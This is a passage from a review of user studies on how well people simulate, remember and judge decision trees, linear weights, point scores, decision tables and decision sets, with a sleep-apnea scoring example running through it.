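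They preregistered the predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the count rose. Time rose with the count on the forward simulation, the "what if" question and the two combined. Trees were the only form for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose.

The experiment's design makes that difference unsurprising. A tree's operation count varies from case to case, so the experiment included short and long paths. A linear model performs the same operations for every case, so the four datasets gave at most four different counts, all within a narrow range. Slack and colleagues also suspect that some people never understood the instructions for the regression and the network. Such people would get the answer wrong however short the calculation was.

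The count also gives the same weight to very different kinds of work. Checking whether 13 is more than 11 is one operation, and so is multiplying −220 by −0.09, though the multiplication takes a person longer. The count is therefore more useful for comparing two paths through a tree than for comparing a tree with a sum.

People consistently failed with the longest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. No tree or regression in the experiment was that long, so the results don't show whether the length or the form caused the failures.

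### Reading a model and remembering it

Rawshan and colleagues also compared trees with weights, but their participants predicted the output of a neural network, using a tree or a list of weights as a simplified explanation of it. One network rated wines from six chemical measurements, and the other sorted mushrooms by six features such as height and width. The researchers called the two mushroom classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that nobody could answer from what they knew about poisonous mushrooms.

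Among the 24 students who thought aloud, those who approximated the weighted sum left out small terms, rounded the rest, and got stuck when the total was close to zero. Those who judged from individual attributes ignored the size of the weights. They remembered which way each attribute pushed the prediction and looked at bars on the screen to see whether its value was high or low. This second group could work much as before when the researchers hid the weights. Students with the tree had to recall each attribute and its threshold in the right order, and one compared a value with 0.56 instead of the correct threshold, 0.72.

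The students also had to find a change to one attribute that would flip the prediction. With weights, some divided the total by a weight. For example, if the total is 290 and the weight for height is 90, height has to fall by a little over 3. Others picked an attribute with a large weight and changed its value until the change felt big enough. With the tree, they moved a value across the threshold at the root or at the last test on the path. With either form, some repeated a change they had made earlier.

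The methods for trees are quick but can fail. The apnea tree predicts apnea for a 65-year-old man with normal blood pressure and a BMI of 33. Changing the root attribute, sex, changes the prediction to "no apnea", but changing the last attribute on his path, age, doesn't, because the tree then tests his BMI and still predicts apnea.

For the main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues tested 340 people online. Each person had a tree of depth two or three, linear weights for three or six attributes, or a mixture of trees and weights. They made 40 forward predictions, with feedback after each, and then tried 40 counterfactual changes. The explanation was in view on some trials, and on others people had to remember it. The size of the explanation made no significant difference. These are the main differences between the forms:

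| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, forward simulation with the explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine, forward simulation from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wine, counterfactual changes | 26.8% | 43.6% |

When people using trees had to work from memory, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. People using weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. This matters for models that doctors are supposed to memorize, though printing the tree on a card avoids the problem.

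The forward scores need adjusting before they can be compared with those of Slack and colleagues, because Rawshan and colleagues chose the cases so that each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would therefore score 90%, and someone who misread it in one of the other 10% of cases would be right by luck. If people made mistakes equally often whether or not the explanation agreed with the network, a score of 78.7% means they followed the tree correctly about 86% of the time, and a score of 65.6% means they followed the weights correctly about 70% of the time.

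The tree and the linear explanation each matched the network 90% of the time, so a person who did the sums exactly would have scored as well as one who followed the tree. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that trees did better on mushrooms because the relationships there are less linear, and because the mushroom tree has two fewer leaves than the wine tree. But non-linear data could hurt only people who relied on impressions of which attributes mattered. The rest of the gap must come from the work of reading and adding.

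The counterfactual result is weaker evidence against trees than it seems. Suppose the tree's threshold for alcohol is 11 but the network switches its answer at 11.6. A person who raises alcohol from 10.5 to 11.1 has read the tree correctly but still fails to change the network's prediction. The researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, and people with trees made smaller changes than people with weights did. Agreement on 90% of the original cases doesn't guarantee that the tree's thresholds match the network's. When someone works a tree by hand, the printed threshold is the real one, so this kind of failure can't occur. On the mushroom data, the forms didn't differ significantly in the counterfactual task.

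Rawshan and colleagues also excluded 300 of their 640 participants for failing questions about how to read the display and the explanations. Slack and colleagues excluded only 70 of 1,000. Rawshan and colleagues' results therefore describe people who could already read the explanations, while Slack and colleagues' results may include many who could not. If more people failed the screening with weights than with trees, the exclusions would have made weights look easier than they are for the general public.

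### Simulating the readers

To explain their results, Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of a person using an explanation. It has a memory from which items fade unless the person uses them, a rule for how quickly and accurately a person decides, and a controller that chooses between strategies. The controller values a strategy by

chance of being right − γ × expected time

where γ is how much the person minds spending time. Reading a number takes one second in the model and a mental calculation takes two.

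For a weighted sum, the difficulty of a decision depends on how far the terms cancel out. The model divides the size of the total by the sum of the sizes of its terms. In the apnea formula, with the constant of −1 counted as a term, a man of 60 or over with hypertension and a BMI under 30 has a total of 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. The sizes of his terms add up to 9, so the ratio is 0.78. A woman in the same age and BMI ranges who also has hypertension has a total of 4 + 4 − 6 − 1 = 1, and the sizes add up to 15, so the ratio is 0.07. The model would predict slower and less accurate decisions about her, even though her sum has only one more term.

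The memory part suggests why trees are harder to recall. Each weight is a single item, the attribute with its number. A tree needs a separate item for each test's attribute, each test's threshold, each branch and each leaf's label. By this count, six weights take 6 items and a full tree of depth three takes 36. Classifying any one case requires only 10 of the 36, but a person who forgets an early one can't continue, while forgetting a small weight often does no harm.

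The researchers tuned three settings of the model to each person's forward predictions. Its accuracy then typically came within 1.8 percentage points of people's across 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and memory condition. For counterfactual changes, the typical error was 5.5 points. With this much tuning, a close fit shows that these strategies could have produced the results, but not that people used them.

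The model is more useful for explaining why the same weights can be easy or hard to use. In its simulations of the wine task, judging by impressions was right 73.3% of the time and rough calculation only 48.1%, no better than guessing. On mushrooms, calculation did better, with 62.7% against 52.8%. Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the larger numbers in the wine data, which make mental arithmetic harder. But one student remembered a mushroom weight of −500, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. In simulations of people who saw both forms, the controller favored the tree even on wine, where judging by impressions was slightly more accurate, because following the tree took 9.1 seconds instead of 11.1.

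### Naming the most important input

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), asked people directly which inputs mattered most, which the previous two experiments did not. The 168 participants who worked in education saw models that predict whether a student will fail, and the 168 who worked in property saw models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw two of four systems: a decision tree, a linear regression, a random forest, and a random forest with a chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction. Everyone also saw how important each input was to the model overall.

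For each system, people predicted the output for one student or house and then named the most important input. They did much better on the second question with the linear formula. In the education group, 72 of 77 people with the formula correctly named the student's first-year grade, compared with 65 of 83 with the tree. The gap was larger for houses. With the formula, 71 of 84 people chose the grade of the house. With the tree, 30 people chose the living area, 24 the size above ground, 20 the grade and 2 the view.

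Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the input at the root of the tree or one at the bottom, even though the instructions had shown them which inputs mattered. A reader could easily make the same mistake with the apnea tree. The wording of the question may have made the problem worse. People saw one student or house but had to name the most important input for the whole model, and some answered for the case in front of them. Bell and colleagues accept that the scores are probably too low for this reason.

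People predicted the output better with the tree than with the formula. The difference was clear for predictions about houses, but could be due to chance for those about students. In the same experiment, the formula was better for seeing which input mattered.

Bell and colleagues conclude more broadly that simple models are no easier to understand than black boxes. The education results do point that way, because people who saw the random forest without a chart predicted its output at least as well as people with the tree. But the people with the forest couldn't run it. They could evidently guess which students it would predict to fail from a student's record, a ranking of the inputs and their own experience of schools, so the question didn't require working through a model. With houses, where guessing was perhaps harder, people who saw the forest without a chart did significantly worse than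 people with the tree.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people to judge statements about explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree. People understood a display of feature importance better than a display of the model itself, but they were also more likely to read things into it that it didn't contain, and were overconfident when they did. The points column of a scoring system is a kind of importance display, so it may well mislead people in the same way. For example, they might treat the 6 points for sex as a measure of how often sex changes the decision.

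### Decision tables

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) reports an older experiment that compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions check a weighted sum of inputs against a threshold. A decision table lists the combinations of conditions with a prediction for each. The grid of 24 apnea profiles would be a decision table if each cell held "apnea" or "no apnea" instead of a total.

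People solved problems with each format, and the researchers recorded whether they were right, how long they took and how confident they were. Decision tables did significantly better on all three measures.

This fits the idea that people do best when the form leaves them the least to work out. A table needs no arithmetic, no path to follow and no memory of rules that have already failed. It also suits "what if" questions, since the reader can change one fact by moving to another cell and then compare the two. The apnea table fits easily on a page, but a full table for Burgess's 21 factors would have over two million entries. The result therefore applies to models with few inputs, or to those whose combinations can be merged into a few columns.

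### Why the results differ

Rawshan and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of rules and weights also disagree. In one, rules helped people predict a model's output more precisely and with less effort, and in another, weights helped more. The experiments gave people different tasks, which explains much of the disagreement.

The experiments differ most in how much arithmetic they required. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people using the regression had to multiply three-digit numbers by decimals exactly, and they often got it wrong. In Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, people could judge from bars whether a value was high or low, without doing arithmetic. The same linear model can be hard or easy to use depending on whether the display leads people to calculate. The display matters less for trees, because following one means making comparisons however the researcher draws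 it.

Having to remember the model favors weights over trees. Slack and colleagues always kept the model on the screen, and people did better with trees. When Rawshan and colleagues hid the explanation, people did better with weights on the wine task. Practice probably contributed, since their participants had dozens of trials with feedback to learn whether each attribute raised or lowered the prediction. Slack and colleagues gave people only one case and one small change for each type of model, and labeled the inputs with letters, so there was little to learn and no prior knowledge to use.

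Additive data make this kind of learning easier. If more alcohol always counts towards the same class of wine, a person can learn that from feedback and use it without recalling any number. If the effect of one attribute depends on another, as it seems to more often with the mushrooms, a single impression of each attribute will mislead. But data that suit a linear model don't help people who have to do the sum, and the regression still came second in Slack and colleagues' experiment even though the data had a straight boundary.

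The forms also help people answer different questions, as the work of Bell and colleagues shows most clearly. A tree shows what to check next. A list of weights shows every input side by side, so people can rank them at a glance, at least when the units are comparable. Experiments in which people only make predictions will tend to favour trees, and those in which they only judge the importance of inputs will tend to favour weights.

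### Integer scores remain untested

All the linear models in these experiments had real-valued weights or were presented as a formula to calculate. No experiment seems to have compared how accurately people work with integer points and with a tree or rule list, although the medical literature may contain one. The closest studies collected opinions and did not measure whether anyone could get the right answer. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) asked 18 clinicians to compare two kinds of point score, one of which gave every rule a single point. *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search* (2022) asked people to rate how interpretable a decision tree and a linear score were, but the score multiplied a patient's age by 0.0262 and weight by 0.0075 instead of using integer points.

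A scoring system's integer points avoid the multiplication and decimals of logistic regression, which probably caused many of the mistakes in Slack and colleagues' experiment. Other difficulties remain. The apnea score has a negative row, two overlapping BMI rows and a cut-off that some totals only just reach. Nobody knows how often these would cause mistakes, or whether people would make them more often than they would take a wrong branch in the tree.

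The score, tree and rule list for apnea would make a good test because they always give the same predictions. If different people worked through the same profiles with each version, a difference in their accuracy could come only from the form and its layout. None of the published experiments has this control. Slack and colleagues came close by using models that all classified the test data correctly, but the tree and the regression could still disagree on other inputs, and only the regression required multiplication.

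Such a test would also need to measure separately how well people work out the prediction and how well they judge the influence of each input. The results so far suggest that people would make fewer mistakes about the prediction with the tree and rank the inputs better with the points, but the evidence for fewer mistakes with the tree comes from experiments with much harder sums than these.

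## Experiments that vary the size of a model

Several groups of researchers have given people smaller and larger models of the same form to see what changes. At some size a person can no longer work through a model reliably, but none of these groups has found a precise limit. People classified cases accurately with trees of up to 11 leaves. Decision sets of ten lines slowed them down but didn't measurably increase their mistakes. They did much worse with a linear formula of eight terms.

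### Seven items or four

Designers usually base their limits on model size on research into memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller observed that people can immediately repeat back about seven items, and can reliably tell apart about six or seven levels of something like loudness. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Miller was cautious about whether the similarity was more than a coincidence. "Seven plus or minus two" still became a rule of thumb, and designers cite it to justify limits such as the maximum of eight coefficients in Zeng and colleagues' prison scores. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) also take it to suggest that explanations should have some size limit, but they add that only experiments can show how large a model may be.

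Later estimates are lower. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* cites the psychologist Nelson Cowan, who put the limit at three to five items when people can't group them or draw on long-term memory. By that estimate, a model should be no larger than the apnea score.

What counts as one item depends on what a person already knows. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who sees only letters, but three to someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. The name CHADS2 helps doctors in the same way, by putting five conditions and their points into one word.

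None of these figures directly limits a task done on paper. A person who works out the apnea score from a card needs only the current row and the running total, and can write the total down. The same is true of a score with 21 rows, just as people can add up a long column of numbers without remembering all of them.

Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gives a more specific reason. In two experiments, people memorised lists of words and then tried to recall one word chosen at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list and very rarely by giving a word that wasn't on it. Oberauer concludes that the limit applies more to temporary links between items, or bindings, than to the items themselves. If this carries over to scores, a doctor working from memory would be more likely to swap the points for hypertension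 and BMI than to forget that the score uses them. A printed sheet shows each condition next to its points, so the reader doesn't have to remember the link.

In theory, accuracy should fall gradually as a model grows, with no sudden drop at seven. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of making a mistake on each row, independent of the other rows. They would get every row right 90% of the time with five rows, 85% with eight and 65% with 21. Their predictions would be right more often than that, since many wrong totals still fall on the correct side of the cut-off.

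Memory matters more when someone has no card or wants to grasp the whole model at once, as the doctors who put the apnea score into words were trying to do. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that rules learned by a machine can help people only within a "cognitive window", which is defined by two bounds and not by a count of items. One bound is on how many possible rules a person would have to search through to learn the right one. The other is on how complex the rules are to apply, based on the length of the shortest program that could do the same job.

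### Linear formulas with two and eight inputs

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on a linear model, with 3,800 participants recruited online. The model predicted the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, and the first three experiments varied its size. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, plus a constant. The other kept those coefficients and the constant, and added six inputs: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

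Some people saw the coefficients and others saw only the model's predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two versions of the model were almost equally accurate, and the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in performance between the groups therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

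The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others practised on 10 apartments, seeing the model's prediction and the real price for each. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The researchers measured how far each guess was from the model's prediction instead of marking it right or wrong.

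People who saw the two-coefficient formula made the closest guesses. People who saw all eight coefficients made the worst guesses, worse even than those of people who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the United States, gave the same results. The researchers had predicted that people would do well with the short formula, but noticed only afterwards that they did badly with the long one. This unpredicted result is probably real, since it occurred in both experiments.

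The long formula required more work but hardly changed the answer. On the ten ordinary apartments, a person who used only bathrooms, floor area and the constant would have arrived at the model's rounded prediction, because the other six terms nearly cancelled out. The readers could not have known this without calculating those terms.

Many people may not have tried to calculate the exact answer. They were paid a flat $2.50, and the calculation for each apartment took eight multiplications, some with large numbers. Those who saw no coefficients had no formula to use, but could base their guesses on the apartments they had practised on. The experiment therefore shows how well people predict a model's output when they are free to estimate. They might do much better with a pencil and a reason to be exact.

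The results don't show whether eight is a sensible cap for a scoring system. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only models with two and eight inputs, so the difficulty could begin at three inputs or at seven. An eight-row score may also be easier to compute than their eight-input model, because it needs no multiplication and rows that don't apply to a patient add nothing to the sum.

The short formula had another, unexpected advantage, which was that people seemed to learn it without being asked to. In a pilot for the third experiment, people priced each new apartment before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had the two-coefficient formula gave prices closer to that prediction. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the values of a bathroom and a square foot from earlier apartments.

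### Running a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that being able to run a model did not make people more likely to trust it when it was right or to overrule it when it was wrong.

On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-coefficient formula made price estimates that were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-input model without its coefficients. People with either model made more accurate estimates than people without one, but on average they would have been more accurate still if they had copied the model's predictions.

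The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used another measure of how far the model changed their minds:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, the researchers found no significant difference in weight of advice between the short visible formula and the long hidden one.

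To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raise the predicted price by $700,000, though few buyers would pay that much for them. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients, including the $350,000 per bathroom, corrected this prediction less than people who could not, and their estimates were worse.

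The effect did not appear in the third experiment, in which people priced all 12 apartments before seeing any model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two explanations for the difference. The coefficients might have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who had just worked out the model's high price might also have anchored on it, adjusting their own estimates too little away from it.

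In the fourth experiment, 800 people saw the two-input model, with or without its coefficients, and didn't have to guess its predictions. Half of them also saw a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who didn't. With the message, both of these groups corrected the model more, and the researchers found no significant difference between them.

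Anchoring on a simulated price can't fully explain this result, because nobody had simulated one. The researchers favour information overload, but the formula in this experiment had only two coefficients. Perhaps a visible calculation makes a price look justified. The red message would help in that case too, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Simulatability is therefore of limited use for catching mistakes. A doctor who calculates the apnea score correctly will reproduce every mistake the score makes. Working it by hand lets the doctor catch a typing error or a wrong sum, as in Slack and colleagues' example of the defence attorney, but the doctor has to look at the patient to recognise that the score is unsuitable for them. Making an estimate before seeing the score may help more, as the third experiment suggests.

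The visible coefficients helped the researchers themselves, who could see at once that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the odd apartments accordingly. A short formula makes it easier to work out which cases a model would get wrong. Someone who inspects the model before anyone uses it has time to do this, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

### Decision sets with more lines, concepts and repetitions

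A decision set can grow by having more rules, longer rules or more specialised terms. Narayanan and colleagues tested which kind of growth slows people down most when they check whether a recommendation agrees with a set of rules. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues extended the work to three tasks and recruited 900 people online.

Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. A typical line listed dairy or vegetables as suitable if the weather was rainy and the alien was grumpy, or if the alien was calm. Each question concerned a different alien with its own rules. People had to name a suitable food or drug (forward simulation), check one that the researchers suggested (verification), or say whether the suggestion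 would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed (counterfactual).

Each person took part in one of three experiments, on either food or medicine:

- **Length:** the decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each recommendation.
- **New concepts:** it used 1, 3 or 5 new concepts. It might define "windy" as meaning that the alien is coughing or checking the news, and then use "windy" in later lines. In another version, the full definition replaced the word wherever it occurred.
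- **Repetition:** the facts about the alien each appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

The next table gives the average change in the time that people took to reach a correct answer:

| Change to the decision set | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each recommendation | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
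| Definitions written out in full instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the facts | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

New concepts had a clear effect for both food and medicine, while the effect of repetition could be due to chance in both. The article states that length had a significant effect only for food, but its table indicates medicine instead. Going from 2 lines to 10 added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds.

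New concepts probably took so much longer because people needed all of them to answer. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the same experiments, explains that the researchers designed the task this way so that nobody could skip a definition. People can glance at an irrelevant line and move on, but they have to work out whether each concept applies and then use the result elsewhere. The gap between one second and six therefore partly reflects the difference between scanning text and processing it.

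People were much faster when the conditions were written out in longer lines than when they were grouped under named concepts. Lage and colleagues had expected the names to save time, as Miller's work on grouping might suggest. A name helps when someone has to remember a group of conditions, but on paper the reader has to look up its meaning on another line. These names were also new and arbitrary. Lage and colleagues mention earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster, so a familiar term such as "obese" might work better than "windy" did in the alien task.

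Some rule lists repeat a condition, like the one for apnea, in which "male" appears in three of the six rules. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that this repetition adds a few seconds at most, less than one would expect from counting the checks, presumably because people remember the answer or skip the rules that don't apply. Methods that learn decision sets often try to reduce the overlap between rules, but Lage and colleagues suggest paying more attention to length and new concepts instead.

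None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The estimated effect of an extra line was close to zero and, if anything, slightly positive. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they seem to have handled longer rules by taking more time.

The type of question had a larger effect on accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about four to five times lower for "what if" questions than for forward simulation. At those odds, someone who gets 95% of the simulations right would get about 80% of the "what if" questions right. Slack and colleagues found no such drop, but they asked people only for the new prediction, while Lage and colleagues had people compare the suggestion with the rules twice, before and after the change.

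These results include only 367 of the 900 people. The researchers excluded almost all the others because they failed the practice questions twice. Ten lines are therefore manageable for people who can already follow such rules. Much of the general public seems to have had trouble with "and", "or" and the instructions before the size of the model mattered.

### Trees with more leaves and longer paths

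Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied 11 trees that sort animals into classes such as birds and reptiles. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, and each test in a tree had two, three or four possible answers (the branching factor). The 69 people who answered at least some of the 98 questions were data-mining experts, computing students and other IT specialists, so most of them knew more about trees than the average doctor or parole officer.

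| Task | Right answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which facts must change, must stay or don't matter for the animal to get another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as not flying among birds | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

In Piltaver and colleagues' classification task, the size of the tree made no difference to accuracy, and the few mistakes seemed to be random slips. Size did affect how long people took, but the number of leaves mattered less than the question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to reach to answer. The researchers compared the same people's times on questions that differed by one step in depth, with the number of leaves and the branching factor held constant. In classification,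 deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated them significantly harder in 16 of 18.

More leaves also slowed people down, mainly on nontrivial questions. If the answer is near the root, a large tree is as quick to use as a small one. For a man of 60 or over, the apnea tree would take two tests even if the branches for everyone else were ten times as large. The number of leaves mattered more when people had to find an unusual property, because they had to scan most of the tree.

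When people rated whole trees, however, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, compared with 0.57 for depth and 0.17 for the branching factor. People judge a tree by its total size, but the time they need for a prediction depends on the path they follow. This fits Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work that a single prediction takes.

Piltaver and colleagues also propose a measure that takes account of the paths:

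c = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here n is the number of leaves, d is the depth of each leaf, and w is the weight the designer gives it. If every weight is 1, the apnea tree has a value of 35, the total length of its ten paths. If each weight is the share of cases that reach the leaf, the measure is the average number of tests per case. A designer could also give more weight to urgent cases, so the measure favours trees with short paths for them. With equal weights, the measure's correlation with the ratings was 0.74.

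A variant that adds up the branching factors along each path did better, at 0.90, or 0.94 when weighted by the number of cases at each leaf. In a tree with only two-way tests, like the apnea tree, this variant is twice the original measure, so it can rank trees differently only when some tests have more than two answers. Neither version did as well as the simple count of leaves, so the better reason to use them is that path length affects how long people take.

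Presentation mattered as much as size. People compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much easier to understand than the other. On average, they preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92 points, a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by 2.31, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. A printed outline like the one for the apnea tree may therefore make the tree seem harder to understand than it is.

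Experience also affected accuracy. When asked which facts would have to change, experts were right 96% of the time and students 83%. On the hardest task, finding an unusual property, the figures were 89% and 64%. Experts and students used the same trees, so anyone who sets a limit on size has to specify who will use the model and for what.

The range of sizes was narrow, and on average people rated even the largest tree as less than difficult, so the experiment can't show at what size people would start to fail. Slack and colleagues did find that people made more mistakes on longer paths, in a study with trees up to ten tests deep and participants who mostly weren't specialists.

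### Letting people's speed choose the tree

A tree's size can be measured by its number of leaves, the length of its paths or its number of inputs, so a method that builds small trees has to choose which of these to reduce. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, instead measured people's speed directly. They generated 500 reasonably accurate trees for each dataset, for example trees with at least 95% accuracy on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. People then worked out a tree's predictions for eight cases, and the average time they took became the tree's score.

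Timing people on all 500 trees would have taken too long. After each round, a statistical model estimated how quickly people would use each remaining tree, based on its similarity to the trees already tested. A computer then picked a tree that people seemed likely to use quickly, or one whose estimate was still very uncertain. The search stopped after ten rounds.

In simulations without people, the researchers had found that the best tree by one measure, such as the number of inputs, could rank poorly by another, such as the average path length. A method that reduces the wrong measure can therefore miss the trees that people find easiest.

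With people, the search on the mushroom dataset moved towards trees with the fewest nodes (tests and leaves together) and the shortest paths. On the census dataset, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, it moved towards trees with the fewest inputs. The researchers conclude that different measures of size matter for different data.

That conclusion is plausible but rests on little evidence. Nine people did the mushroom task and seven did the census task, all of them machine-learning researchers, and the differences in their times were not statistically significant. Each search ran only once, and a second run on the same data might have produced a different result. The layout may also have contributed, because people saw a list of the facts that the tree used, and a tree with fewer inputs gave them a shorter list to look through.

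A pilot with members of the public shows why such searches are difficult. Lage and coauthors timed 33 people on a tree with medium-length paths and 24 others on a tree with long paths. The groups averaged 31.6 and 30.9 seconds per question, but times varied so much between people that the pilot could easily have missed a real difference. They estimated that a full search with groups of that size would cost about $1,000, and used a few colleagues instead.

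## What users say they find understandable

Asking people which model they find easier to understand takes much less work than timing them as they use it. The answers are useful because doctors who dislike a model may not use it, even if they can work it out well by hand. But people who say they understand a model may still get its predictions wrong.

### Students' comparisons of trees and rules

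Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), in *User-oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability*, asked 100 students to compare models in pairs and say which they found more understandable. The models were trees and rules that six learning programs had produced from two small public datasets. One is about labour contracts, which the researchers expected students to know something about, and the other is about prescribing contact lenses.

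The comparisons were turned into a ranking with the analytic hierarchy process, which gives each model a weight so that the ratios between weights match people's judgements as closely as possible. If someone finds model A twice as understandable as B, and B three times as understandable as C, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These weights imply that A is six times as understandable as C, so comparing A and C directly shows whether the person's answers are consistent.

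The students rated trees as more understandable than rules. *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) reports that the students preferred larger models for the labour contracts dataset and smaller ones for the contact lenses dataset. Allahyari and Lavesson attribute this to the students' knowledge, since people who know a subject may learn something from the extra steps and inputs of a larger model. That may be right, but with only two datasets, other differences between them could also explain the result. The study measured only perceived understandability, as Slack and colleagues note, so it doesn't show how well the students could have used the models.

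Some doctors have also found models too short. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree for this reason. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which gives every input a weight. For each fact about the patient, it adds

ln(share of ill patients with this fact / share of other patients with this fact)

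A symptom twice as common among ill patients as among others adds 0.69, and a symptom half as common subtracts 0.69. The explanation listed the facts for and against the diagnosis separately. These doctors therefore preferred something like a long point score with decimals, which would have been much harder for them to work out by hand than the tree.

There are also general arguments for each form. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite the view that decision sets are easier to interpret than rule lists because a reader can take one rule at a time. They suspect that trees have an advantage over written rules because a drawing shows what "and" means, with each further condition leading down a narrower branch. They also cite a review by Alex Freitas that compares several types of classifier and points out drawbacks of measuring interpretability by size alone. For example, the smallest possible model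 gives everyone the same prediction, which anyone can apply but few people would accept as an explanation.

### Short rules and convincing rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes in applying it, and plausible if people are likely to accept it. One program produced rules to explain why some cities have a high quality of living. Users rated two of these rules very differently, although both are easy to apply. They gave a high rating to the rule that a city has a high quality of living if it has hosted the Summer Olympics, and a low rating to a rule that combined the number of records made in a city with the number of companies there.

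A short rule can separate two classes without describing either in much detail. A trunk is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but a fuller description would include its size, tusks and ears. In a mushroom dataset, a foul smell picks out 2,160 poisonous mushrooms without a mistake. A longer rule with five conditions, including a white veil and closely spaced gills, picks out 2,192, also without a mistake. Fürnkranz and colleagues find rules like the longer one more convincing, though someone sorting mushrooms by hand would surely prefer to check only the smell.

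To see whether other people agreed, the researchers paid crowd workers in the United States, Britain and Canada to compare a shorter rule with a longer one and rate their preference on a five-point scale. The rules in each pair covered about the same number of cases and were usually about equally reliable. The researchers chose topics that people would understand without being able to tell which rules were true.

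| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Correlation between length and preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

The correlation is Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 (people always prefer shorter rules) to 1 (they always prefer longer ones). The results for cities and mushrooms are statistically significant, but the test treats every judgement as independent. The mushroom result comes from only ten pairs of rules with 25 judgements each, so one or two unusual pairs could account for much of it. The safer conclusion is only that the workers had no general preference for short rules.

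Fürnkranz and colleagues looked for explanations in the psychology of judgement. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student with a concern for social justice. 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller. Some people may read "and" as adding groups together, as in "he invited friends and colleagues", so a longer rule would seem to them to cover more cases.

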